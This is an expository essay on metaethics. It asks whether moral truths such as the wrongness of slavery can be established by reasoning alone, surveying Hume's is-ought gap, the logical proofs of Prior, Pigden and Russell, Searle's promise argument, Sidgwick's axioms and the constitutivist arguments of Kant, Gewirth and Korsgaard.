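# Moral error, and whether a correct ethics can be worked out by reasoning alone

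## What it means to reason one's way to a correct ethics

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with whether moral judgements can be true, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. One of its oldest questions is whether people can establish right and wrong by thinking, as they establish the properties of triangles. Many philosophers have hoped so. For example, could a brilliant recluse who grew up without any moral teaching work out that slavery is wrong, given as much time as needed and no mistakes in reasoning?

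Versions of the recluse appear early in the literature. Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and philosopher, argued in *Proposition I* of his *Discourse* on natural religion (1706) that a young man with no learning or experience of the world would give correct answers about geometry and about right and wrong if someone merely asked him questions. Clarke credited the observation to Plato. He was presumably thinking of the *Meno*, in which Socrates questions a slave boy until the boy sees how to double a square. Socrates asks him only about geometry, so the scene supports Clarke's claim about geometry but doesn't test his claim about right and wrong. In Clarke's text, the words about right and wrong are in square brackets, apparently as an addition.

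Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, doubted that skill in reasoning is enough for practical wisdom. He observed that young people become good geometers, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular cases that become familiar only with time. Immanuel Kant argued in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that a person with no experience of the world can tell what duty requires, but that seeing which cases a moral law covers takes judgement sharpened by experience. On this view, a recluse could know the moral law and still need to learn what happens on a plantation in order to apply the law there.

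### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says a recluse could work out a correct ethics by reasoning alone may be making any of three claims. The deduction claim is that moral truths follow, by valid steps, from premises that no reasoner can reject. The convergence claim is that all careful reasoners would end up with the same moral view, wherever they started. The progress claim is that societies have historically grown more moral because they reasoned better.

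Suppose there is a sound proof that slavery is wrong, but no slaveholder reads it, and slavery ends because hired labour becomes cheaper. The deduction claim then holds, at least for slavery, but the progress claim fails. Clarke similarly noted that whole nations do not know that a square has twice the area of a triangle with the same base and height, and that their ignorance is no argument against the theorem.

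Agreement can also exist without proof. Nearly everyone finds the smell of rotten meat disgusting without having deduced that it is. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought moral agreement had roughly this kind of source. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), he traced blame to a feeling that people, because of how their minds work, cannot help having when they meet barbarity or treachery. If he was right, the convergence claim could be true even though the deduction claim is false. Every careful person might condemn slavery on learning what it involves, without being able to deduce that it is wrong.

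That example works only if the careful reasoners are all human, or similar enough to humans. A reasoner with a different emotional make-up would have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Hume himself asked, at the start of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, whether moral judgements should be the same for every rational being or rest on the particular constitution of the human species. People who expect careful reasoners to converge often don't say whether they mean all rational beings or only humans.

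Deduction is more closely linked to convergence. If nobody can reject the premises and every step is valid, anyone careful enough to follow the proof has to accept the conclusion. Such people will therefore agree on whatever the proof covers, though they need not agree on questions that no proof covers. Clarke accepted this consequence. He allowed some latitude in hard cases, such as the Spartan law that let boys steal, but granted that a nation of rational and considerate people whose moral notions were directly contrary to his own would be "a weighty objection". He did not think anyone had found such a nation.

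The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Applied to human inquirers, the convergence claim is that no moral disagreement is radical. Nobody has settled this by observation, because actual disputants are rarely free of bias, bad information and self-interest. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time.

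Moral progress does not require convergence either. Suppose two countries both whip people for having epileptic fits, which they mistake for wickedness. Physicians discover what causes the fits, and both countries stop the whippings. Each has become more humane by reasoning better, but they may always disagree about euthanasia without either being wrong about the facts.

Not every moral improvement comes from better argument. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people won more liberty by contesting the terms of work after emancipation than the a priori arguments of many white abolitionists would have established. Whether this is evidence against the progress claim depends on what counts as reasoning. Anderson treats the new labour regimes as experiments from which societies learned, and learning from experiments is a kind of reasoning, though not one available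 to someone cut off from society.

These distinctions matter when people cite history as evidence. Tully mentions in a note to *Moral Error Theory* (revised in 2025) that agreement has grown over the centuries that slavery and torture are wrong and that women should vote. One would expect this trend if all three claims were true, but also if all three were false and trade or conquest had spread a single set of attitudes. Growing agreement is therefore a reason to investigate its causes, but it cannot replace that investigation.

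### Moral error, realism and the two kinds of value

A father pays his son more than his daughter for the same chores and thinks this fair. Years later he decides that he was wrong. If he is right the second time, his earlier judgement was a moral error, which means a mistaken moral judgement. This definition leaves open what makes a moral judgement correct, because philosophers disagree about that.

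Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, just as the number of coins in a jar stays the same whatever people guess. Even a guess that everyone agrees on can be wrong. Likewise, realists hold that the father's arrangement could be unfair even if he, his children and the whole town approved of it.

Anti-realists deny this in different ways. Some accept that there are moral truths but think they depend on someone's attitudes, much as a banknote's value depends entirely on people's readiness to accept it. One can still be mistaken about a banknote, for instance by trying to spend one that the bank withdrew last year. Similarly, a relativist, who thinks that moral truth varies with the standards of a person or group, can say that the father misjudged by standards he himself accepted. Non-cognitivists go further and deny that moral convictions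 are beliefs. They take the conviction that eating meat is wrong to be an attitude towards eating meat, such as dislike. So a person can reject realism and still use the idea of moral error, although what counts as an error will differ between views.

Moral error theory, despite its name, is a separate idea. It goes back to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who published *Ethics* in 1977. Tully divides it into two theses, that moral statements are meant to describe moral facts and that no such facts exist. He compares moral statements to the accusations of witchcraft at Salem. The accusers meant to describe people with magical powers, but nobody had such powers, so every accusation was false. An error theorist would therefore say that the father was wrong both when he called his arrangement fair and when he called it unfair. On this theory, he did not correct a moral error, because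 there was no correct moral judgement for him to move to.

Knowledge is a priori when its justification does not rest on observation. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, and we can know this without measuring anyone. But we can't know Ann's height without observation. In its purest form, the deduction claim is about a priori knowledge, which is why its defenders keep returning to geometry and why a recluse is a convenient test subject.

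Something has terminal value for a person who wants it for itself, and instrumental value for a person who wants it as a means to something else. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume gives the example of a man who is asked why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. He may also say that he needs health for his work, and that he works for money and wants money for pleasure, but those reasons end there too. Hume argues that every such chain of reasons must end somewhere, because something has to be desirable for itself if anything else is to be desirable as a means to it.

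Errors can occur at either end of such a chain, and Hume illustrated the difference with two killings. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, which was a mistake of fact. Nero made no such mistake when he had his mother Agrippina killed, since he knew exactly who she was and what he was doing. Hume thought that people detest Nero's crime because they have feelings to which he had become hardened, not because they notice some relation that he missed.

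The same contrast applies to slaveholders. If one believes that the people he holds are content, evidence to the contrary will change his mind about the facts, and perhaps about slavery. Another knows that the people he holds suffer and does not care. One of the main disagreements between Hume and the rationalists, who trace moral knowledge to reason, is whether any argument could show this second man that he has made a mistake.

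### Clarke and Kant against Hume

Clarke's *Discourse* grew out of public lectures that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, aimed to establish all fundamental moral truths along with most religious doctrine. Clarke held that things stand in eternal relations to one another, and that these relations make some actions fit and others unfit, as plainly as one number is greater than another. He thought it fitter to save an innocent man in one's power than to let him die, and compared anyone who denies this to someone who denies that the whole equals the sum of its parts. He conceded that although nobody can withhold assent from a plain truth of arithmetic, anyone can see what is right and decline to do it. He attributed all such failures to carelessness or corrupt passion. Kant, writing eighty years later, located the source of duty in pure reason. He argued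 that the rule against lying binds every rational being, so it cannot be based on human nature or human circumstances, and he set out to derive duty from the bare idea of a law for all such beings. He also thought that reason can move people to act through respect for the moral law, a feeling he thought reason itself produces.

Hume had already attacked the doctrine of eternal fitnesses in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of his *Treatise* (1739–40). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* summarises his main argument as follows: moral distinctions can influence what people do; reason alone cannot; so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. The argument depends chiefly on the second claim. Hume explains in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and that without some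 such desire the sum would not move him to act. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve it, and even then the fault lies in the belief. He therefore held that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Against the comparison with geometry, he gave the example of a sapling that grows up and kills its parent tree. It stands in the same relations to that tree as a murderer does to the parent he kills, yet nobody blames it. He added that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) insists that none of this made him a moral sceptic, and he gave reason the large task of finding out what actions lead to. Scholars still disagree about exactly what his theses mean. But on his account, a recluse with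 perfect logic and no feelings could not tell virtue from vice, while one with ordinary human sympathy might condemn slavery as soon as he learned what it was.

### The steps between clear thinking and a correct ethics

The expectation that a clear thinker with enough time would arrive at the correct ethics depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Moral conclusions would have to follow from premises that a determined opponent cannot reject, or merely being an agent would have to commit one to them. People who start from bad moral views would have to be able to discover this for themselves. It is also an open question whether a person with a bizarre ultimate aim but no false beliefs is making a mistake. Finally, different people reflecting under ideal conditions would have to reach the same view.

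Reflection also has to begin with people's existing beliefs, which have a history. The historian Christopher Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even organised opposition to slavery was contingent, meaning that it might never have taken hold had earlier events gone differently. If such accidents, or evolutionary pressures, explain what people believe about right and wrong, we still need a reason to think those beliefs are true. A civilisation that reasoned for a very long time might reach the same moral views wherever it started, or it might reach different views depending on its initial beliefs.

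## What deduction can and cannot yield in ethics

A proof that slavery is wrong would need premises, which could be plain facts, such as what happens to people on plantations, or moral claims so obvious that they need no argument. Hume thought neither would work. The philosopher Charles Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought* that Hume believed he had already shown that no substantial moral claim is self-evident. Hume then added his remark about "is" and "ought" to rule out the remaining possibility, that someone could deduce moral truths from self-evident truths of another kind.

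Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, illustrates the gap with a believer who reasons that he ought to do something because God commands it. The conclusion doesn't follow until he adds the moral principle that he ought to do whatever God commands. An abolitionist who argues that slavery is wrong because slaves suffer likewise assumes that it is wrong to make people suffer in that way. This assumption is easy to overlook because nearly everyone grants it.

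Hume relied on an old idea, taught by his logic professor at Edinburgh, that nothing can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it was already in the premises. This is true of syllogisms ("All Greeks are mortal; Socrates is a Greek; so Socrates is mortal"), which made up most of the logic Hume is likely to have studied, but false of some other valid arguments.

### Prior and the tea-drinkers

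Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended Hume's principle in a book in 1949 and abandoned it in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960). Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, simplifies his main example as follows:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Prior's inference is valid because "A or B" is true whenever A is true, whatever B is. The premise is a fact about English habits, so if the either-or conclusion is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact.

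Someone might reply that the either-or sentence isn't really moral, since it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. Prior then uses it as a premise:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid. If one of two options must hold and tea-drinking is ruled out, only the option about shooting is left. Tea-drinking is common in England, but that doesn't affect the argument's validity, which requires only that the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. The conclusion is plainly moral, and on the reply we are considering, neither premise is. So a simple ban on deriving "ought" from "is" fails whichever way we classify the either-or sentence.

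These arguments are useless in practice. If tea-drinking is common, the argument for shooting New Zealanders has a false premise, and if it isn't, the argument for the either-or sentence has one. But this defends Hume only if there is a general reason why all such arguments must be useless, and another of Prior's examples looks more useful: undertakers are church officers; therefore, if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Someone who already thinks church officers ought to be reverent could use this argument to reach a new conclusion about undertakers.

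Pigden found a general reason, which he illustrated with an example about hedgehogs. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. We learn nothing about hedgehogs from this. We could replace "hedgehogs" with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument would still be valid. Pigden proved that every non-logical word that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises can be replaced in this way.

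To prove this, suppose that replacing "hedgehog" with "teapot" could give us true premises and a false conclusion. The premises never mention hedgehogs, so they would stay true if "hedgehog" meant "teapot". The original argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it was never valid. The same proof works for "ought". In the undertaker example, we can replace "ought to be reverent" with "are hedgehogs" throughout the conclusion, and the argument stays valid. In the argument for shooting New Zealanders, replacing "ought" only in the conclusion would make the argument invalid, but there a premise already contains "ought".

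Pigden's proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", not a logical word like "or". Many logicians disagree and have built deontic logics, which have special rules for "ought", such as the rule that whatever is obligatory is permissible. Pigden thinks these rules are disputable moral claims, not part of logic. His example is Martin Luther, who believed that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary, but also that some of those acts break God's law. People would then sometimes be obliged to do what they cannot. Luther may have been wrong, but Pigden doubts that logic alone can show it. The logician Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result without Pigden's assumption. In his version, if facts alone entail a conclusion containing the words "we ought to smite the godless", they also entail the same conclusion with "godly" in place of "godless".

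### What Russell's theorem proves

The philosopher Gillian Russell also allows "ought" to be a logical word. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, she starts with a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of them are "superb", meaning roughly that everything in them is as it ought to be. "Jones ought to pay" is true if Jones pays in every superb world. Suppose we keep all the facts the same and change only which worlds are superb. "Tea-drinking is common in England" stays true, but "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" can go from true to false. Russell calls a sentence normative if such a change can turn it from true to false. She calls a set of premises descriptive if, whenever all of them are true, they all stay true under any such change.

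Her theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless they guarantee that the conclusion is true whichever worlds are superb. To prove it, suppose that the premises are true and that some change in which worlds are superb would make the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they remain true after the change. The argument then has true premises and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.

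Prior's either-or sentence is normative on her definition. But when tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whatever the standards are, so deriving it falls under the exception. The theorem doesn't apply to the argument for shooting New Zealanders, because one of its premises is the either-or sentence, which isn't descriptive.

The exception also covers some more serious arguments. If a doctor cannot be in two places at once, then it is not the case that she ought to be, at least if "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes used this principle against Hume in 1964. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected to an earlier version of the theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", which also seems to derive a norm from a fact. Russell's current version allows both inferences, because no choice of superb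 worlds could make their conclusions false while their premises are true.

The exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. If the premises stay true under every change of standards and entail the conclusion, the conclusion must stay true too. Russell's proof therefore allows facts to entail an "ought", but only when it makes no difference which standards are correct. It does make a difference for slavery. If we hold every fact about the plantations fixed but choose superb worlds that contain plantations, "slavery ought not to exist" is false, so those facts don't entail it by logic alone.

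This assumes that any facts can be combined with any choice of superb worlds. A moral realist may object that slavery could not have been right, given what it does to people. Pigden replies that such a link, even if necessary, is not a truth of logic. Water may be H2O necessarily, but nobody can deduce from logic alone that a glass of water contains hydrogen. So these theorems are compatible with moral realism and with the view that moral claims are ordinary factual claims. Russell argues in *Barriers to entailment* (2023) that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for other gaps, such as the one between premises about the past and conclusions about the future. Pigden points out that nobody takes the gap between past and future to show that predictions cannot be true.

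### Searle's promise

Logic alone doesn't get us from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife" either. We also need the definition of "bachelor". Perhaps some word has a definition that connects facts with duties. The American philosopher John Searle thought that "promise" was such a word, and his *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) contains the best-known attempt to cross the gap:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
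2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from the words to a promise by adding a fact about English usage and some facts about the occasion, such as that Jones is sober, serious and not acting in a play. The step from the promise to an obligation relies on a definition, since he thinks promising is placing oneself under an obligation. He thinks the last two steps follow from what "obligation" and "ought" mean, as long as other things are equal.

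James and Judith Thomson objected to the words "other things being equal" in Searle's argument. Suppose Jones has promised to pay five dollars but needs the money to save a relative from starvation. Claiming that other things are equal means claiming that no duty like the one to his relative outweighs the promise, which looks like a moral premise. Searle had anticipated this worry and offered to move the phrase into the conclusion, so that he derives only "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden thinks this change works, since the conclusion is still a moral claim even with a condition attached.

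The more serious objection is to the step from the promise to the obligation. It goes back to the British philosopher R. M. Hare, and Pigden defends a version of it. William Godwin, an English radical of the 1790s, held that we should do what is right whether or not we have promised to, and that a promise to do wrong has no force. Hardly anyone agrees with him, but he understood what a promise was. If someone can understand promising and still deny that promises bind us, the obligation to keep a promise isn't part of what "promise" means. According to Pigden, the meaning implies only that, under the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay.

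He compares this with duelling. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Catholicism, and Wellington challenged him. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought, and he did both, firing into the air and then apologising. Plenty of people at the time knew these rules and thought duelling barbaric, so knowing what the rules demanded didn't settle whether he ought to have fought. Slavery had such rules too. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help catch runaways when officials called on them. Someone in Boston who refused broke a legal obligation, but it doesn't follow that he did anything wrong.

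Searle answered that an obligation requires some kind of consent, which Winchelsea never gave. Pigden replied that people throughout history have felt bound by duties they never agreed to, such as duties to parents and kings. Even if Searle were right about consent, Godwin could consistently ask why consent should bind anyone.

Hindriks (2012), in *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, is more sympathetic to Searle. He reconstructs the argument so that it is valid and finds that its success depends on whether a group can create an obligation just by accepting a rule, without any supporting moral principle. In his example, Americans accept that dollar bills are legal tender, and a creditor has to accept legal tender in payment of a debt. So if a debtor offers a dollar bill, we can infer that the creditor is obliged to accept it. Hindriks draws on Margaret Gilbert, who argues that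 such obligations are social and not moral. If she is right, Searle has derived an "ought" from an "is", but not a moral "ought". For that, he would need the further premise that we morally ought to follow the rules in question.

Pigden thinks Hume himself tried to derive that premise from facts. Hume defined virtue as any mental quality that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and observed that people approve of keeping promises and dislike seeing them broken. With such definitions, he could infer that we ought to keep promises. On Pigden's reading, Hume denied only that we could get from facts to duties by logic alone. Pigden himself doesn't accept the definitions, because even an informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that isn't a virtue.

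### Sidgwick's axioms

A proof that slavery is wrong seems to need a moral premise. Kant, and later Alan Gewirth, hoped to find one in the nature of agency. Henry Sidgwick thought that careful reflection could show some moral principles to be self-evident, like the axioms of mathematics. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he required an axiom to have clear terms, to still seem evident after careful thought, and to be consistent with the other axioms. He also held that one should suspend judgement about an axiom if people who are no more likely than oneself to be mistaken reject it. Most of the moral rules of common sense failed these tests, but he thought that a few abstract principles passed.

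Sidgwick's axiom of justice is that it cannot be right for one person to treat another in a way that would be wrong if their places were reversed, unless there is some relevant difference in their natures or circumstances. The axiom of prudence is that a smaller good now is not preferable to a greater good later merely because it comes sooner. The axiom of benevolence is that each person should count anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, or he is less sure of it or less able to bring it about. Sidgwick derived benevolence from two further claims: that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being should aim at good in general, not only a part of it.

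Sidgwick conceded that these principles are too abstract to determine directly what we should do in a particular case. A slaveholder can accept the axiom of justice and say that race is a relevant difference, because the axiom doesn't specify which differences are relevant. It is harder for him to accept benevolence and still defend slavery. If the good of the people he owns counts as much as his own, the facts about plantations are very strong evidence that he should free them. So if everyone had to accept benevolence, the deduction claim would be well supported, at least for slavery.

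Sidgwick came to think that reason does not require everyone to accept the principle of benevolence. If a ship's captain finds a runaway slave in the hold and hides him, the captain risks prison and the loss of his ship. If he hands the man over, he will sleep well and lose nothing. By the principle of benevolence, he should hide the runaway, who has far more at stake. But it also seemed rational to Sidgwick for a person to put his own happiness first, because he thought the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, so that a man has a special concern with his own life that he doesn't have with anyone else's.

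Whether argument can persuade the captain depends on what he claims. If he says that his happiness is important from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can ask why the runaway's is less important. If he says only that he himself ought to pursue his own happiness, his claim doesn't imply that the runaway's happiness matters. Sidgwick called this conflict between self-interest and benevolence the dualism of practical reason. It comes from the further claim that a rational person may treat his own good as his ultimate aim, which Sidgwick could neither refute nor bring himself to drop. The axiom of prudence doesn't create the conflict, because it requires only that the captain care about next year as much as today, and a thoroughly benevolent person can do that.

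He saw that the conflict would disappear if God rewarded benevolence and punished selfishness, because the captain would then gain in the long run by hiding the runaway. But he didn't think ethics could prove that God does so. Without such a guarantee, he believed, reason would support both sides whenever duty and self-interest conflict, and the stronger non-rational impulse would decide. He ended the first edition by calling the attempt to construct a perfect ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure". Some later utilitarians have tried to defend benevolence by arguing that evolution explains away the appeal of egoism.

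### What an argument needs in its hearer

The captain rejects a premise, but a hearer can also accept every premise and refuse to draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll described such a hearer in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not yet grant that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this, has Achilles write it down as another premise, and asks why he must accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs another "if" to connect the longer list of premises with the conclusion, then another, and he is still adding them months later.

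Carroll didn't explain the moral of his story. On the usual reading, a rule of inference is not another premise. A reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion at some point, and adding premises won't make him do it. Imagine a slaveholder who grants that nobody may own a person, and that the woman in his kitchen is a person, but who won't conclude that he may not own her. We can show him that he is being illogical, but if he doesn't mind, we have nothing further to offer him.

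Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, extended the point to all arguments and all minds in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). According to the summary in MinibearRex's (2012) repost of the essay on the forum LessWrong, minds are physical processes, so for any argument, one could in principle specify a mind that responds with any given conclusion. No argument can therefore convince every possible mind. Even if the recluse had a sound proof that slavery is wrong, there could be a mind that read it and remained unconvinced.

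Yudkowsky's reasoning applies equally to arithmetic, so it gives no special reason to conclude, as some people do, that morality is arbitrary. A mind could read a proof that there are infinitely many primes and conclude that there are nine. Another could expect the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. We don't call number theory or astronomy arbitrary because such minds are possible. A good argument can fail to persuade someone who reasons badly. People who call a proof compelling usually mean only that nobody can reject it without making a mistake.

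This reply seems right but limited. The case against slavery is not shown to be bad by the fact that some possible mind would be unmoved by it. But the reply gives no evidence that the case is good, because an astrologer could say the same about a mind unmoved by the case for astrology. To show that ethics is like mathematics in the way that matters, we would have to show that rejecting the first principles of ethics is a mistake.

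In science and everyday arithmetic, we can often show that a person is wrong by their own standards. An engineer who adds up loads wrongly may see her bridge fall down when she wanted it to stand. The mind that expects the sun not to rise could admit that it was wrong this morning and insist that its long record of failure is a good sign for tomorrow, so we can't force even that mind to change. But it keeps failing at something it is trying to do. The selfish captain doesn't fail in this way, because he wanted to keep his ship and he kept it.

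Proofs depend on axioms even in pure mathematics, which may look like a better match for ethics because its theorems don't have to work in practice. Rationalists like Clarke liked to use triangles as examples, and the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles depends on Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians developed geometries in which that axiom is false and found that they are consistent if Euclid's is. Mathematicians now study all of these geometries without having to say which one is true. Physicists rely partly on measurement to work out which one describes physical space.

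Ethics has something like rival geometries too. One system includes Sidgwick's benevolence, another replaces it with the captain's egoism, and Sidgwick could find no contradiction in either. But the captain can't just study both systems, because he has to decide what to do about the runaway in his hold. There is also no agreed way to test which system is correct, as we can test a geometry by measuring space. He might consult his moral intuitions, and if he finds it obvious that the runaway's life matters more than his ship, that may be a good reason to hide him. But for two thousand years people reported that Euclid's axiom was obvious, and it turned out to be false as a claim about physical space.

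Sidgwick thought that sane, well-informed and consistent people could be egoists, and he was never able to find their mistake. The parallel with mathematics also obscures this possibility, because mathematicians rarely meet anyone who follows the proof about primes and still rejects it. The comparison makes it sound as though only a very strange mind could resist a moral proof.

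## Attempts to derive morality from rational agency

Sidgwick's case against the selfish captain needed a premise that the captain could consistently reject. A more ambitious strategy is to look for a premise he already accepts. The captain acts for reasons when he sets a course, counts the water barrels or decides whether to search the hold. If nobody can act without accepting certain principles, and morality follows from those principles, then the captain is already committed to morality, even if he hasn't noticed.

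Constitutivism tries to derive morality from what constitutes agency, meaning the features without which a person would not be acting at all. Ferrero (2009) explains in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that this strategy works only if the norms of rationality and morality follow from those features and we have no choice about being agents. If both claims are true, moral norms bind everyone, whatever they want, unlike the rules of chess, which bind only people who have a reason to play.

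Constitutivists begin with a value judgement that the captain himself makes whenever he acts, for instance that his voyage is worth making, so they don't have to deduce an "ought" from plain facts. They try to show that he can't consistently make this judgement while denying that the runaway has rights. If he sees the inconsistency but doesn't change his mind, as Carroll's Tortoise might not, he is still making a mistake.

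Constitutivists usually hope to do without the independent moral facts that realists believe in, which brings them close to constructivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice.

### Kant's false promise

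Kant's most famous example is a man who borrows money on a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. In the man's own voice, the argument against him runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever I act for a reason, I act on a rule of my own, which Kant calls a maxim. Mine is: "When I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, though I know I never will."
2. A moral law would have to bind me simply because I am rational, whatever I want.
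3. So it can't tell me to pursue any particular aim. It can require only that my maxim have the form of a law for every rational being.
4. So I should act only on maxims that I can will to be universal laws.
5. If everyone who was short of money made false promises, nobody would believe them, and nobody could borrow money in this way.
6. So I can't will that everyone act on my maxim and also will to get money by acting on it.
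7. So I shouldn't make the promise.

Kant argued that anyone who acts has to think of himself as free, and that a free will is subject to the moral law. Later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he described our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no proof. Scholars disagree about whether he had given up on this derivation.

The argument depends mostly on the move from step 3 to step 4. In step 3, a law for every rational being is a principle that applies to everyone. The captain has such a principle, since he thinks that each person should look after himself and applies this to the runaway as well as to himself. Step 4 also requires him to be willing for everyone to act on his maxim. A poker player can think that every player has good reason to bluff without wanting the others to do it. Step 3 doesn't show why the captain can't take the same attitude to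 selfishness.

The results of the test in step 4 depend on how we word the maxim. A man who eats out on Mondays to get a quiet meal fails the test, because restaurants wouldn't be quiet if everyone did the same, but he does nothing wrong. A slaveholder whose maxim is to enslave only Africans can will that everyone act on it, since he isn't African. We could forbid him to mention race, but then we would be deciding which differences are relevant, as we had to with Sidgwick's axiom of justice. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel objected that Kant's test is empty, and that it finds contradictions only if we assume that some institution, such as property, ought to exist. Kant has an answer in the case of the false promise, because the borrower himself relies on people believing promises, but a slaveholder needn't rely on anything that his maxim would destroy.

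### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the agent's own purposes. The philosopher Donald Regan doubts that the method works but calls it his favourite version of the neo-Kantian project. Gewirth begins with someone who wants something in particular, whereas John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* begins with someone who doesn't know what he values. Regan finds the concerns of such a person irrelevant.

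The first six steps below follow *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), a Pomona College course handout, and the last two follow the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

1. I do something for a purpose.
2. So my purpose is good.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I need them to achieve my purposes.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
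5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. So everyone else ought at least to refrain from interfering with them.
7. What justifies my claim to this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
8. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

"Good" in step 2 means only that the agent sees something in his purpose that makes it worth pursuing. Even this is controversial, since people sometimes seem to do things in which they see no good, such as smashing a plate in a rage. Fix (2026) argues in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* that a constitutivist account of our capacity to act can allow for such apparent counterexamples and explain why they are odd. Gewirth could probably accept that, since he needs the captain to see good only in some of his purposes, as someone crossing an ocean presumably does.

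The most important step in Gewirth's argument is from "I need freedom" to "I have a right to it". He defends it by supposing the opposite. If other people had no duty to leave my freedom alone, it would be permissible for them to take it away, and so permissible for me to be without it. But I have already accepted that I must have it, so anyone who denies that others have this duty seems to contradict himself.

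The standard objection is that "must" and "permissible" don't conflict here. "I must have freedom" means that I can't achieve my purposes without it, and "others may take it" means that they would break no duty by taking it, so both can be true. A chess player whose king is in check must get it to safety or lose, but it doesn't follow that her opponent ought to leave the king alone. The captain can likewise say that he needs his freedom and will fight for it, without claiming that anyone owes it to him.

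If the captain did claim a right, the last two steps would be hard to resist, because he could not say that having purposes gives him a right to freedom and deny that it gives the runaway one. But if he claims only a need, then to be consistent he has to admit only that the runaway has the same need. The runaway then has an excellent reason to stay hidden and the captain has no reason to help him, which is the same position Sidgwick left them in.

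Kant and Gewirth also disagree about what agents have to accept, so they can't both have found what every agent is committed to. Deryck Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth's argument at length, points out that Gewirth claimed the same status for his principle as Kant did for his, but that it is incompatible with Kant's rule that we should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Kant thought this rule forbids suicide, but Gewirth's principle gives people rights over their own freedom and well-being, and they can waive those rights.

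### Korsgaard's argument from practical identity

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures that became a book, began from something more personal than Gewirth's bare purposes. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. I can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so I need a reason in order to act.
2. I get my reasons from descriptions under which I value myself, such as being a mother or a sailor. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
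3. I could give up nearly any one of them, but if I had none, I would have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. I need some practical identity because I am human, which here means being a creature that reflects and needs reasons.
5. So if I act for any reason at all, I must value my own humanity.
6. So I must value the humanity of other people.

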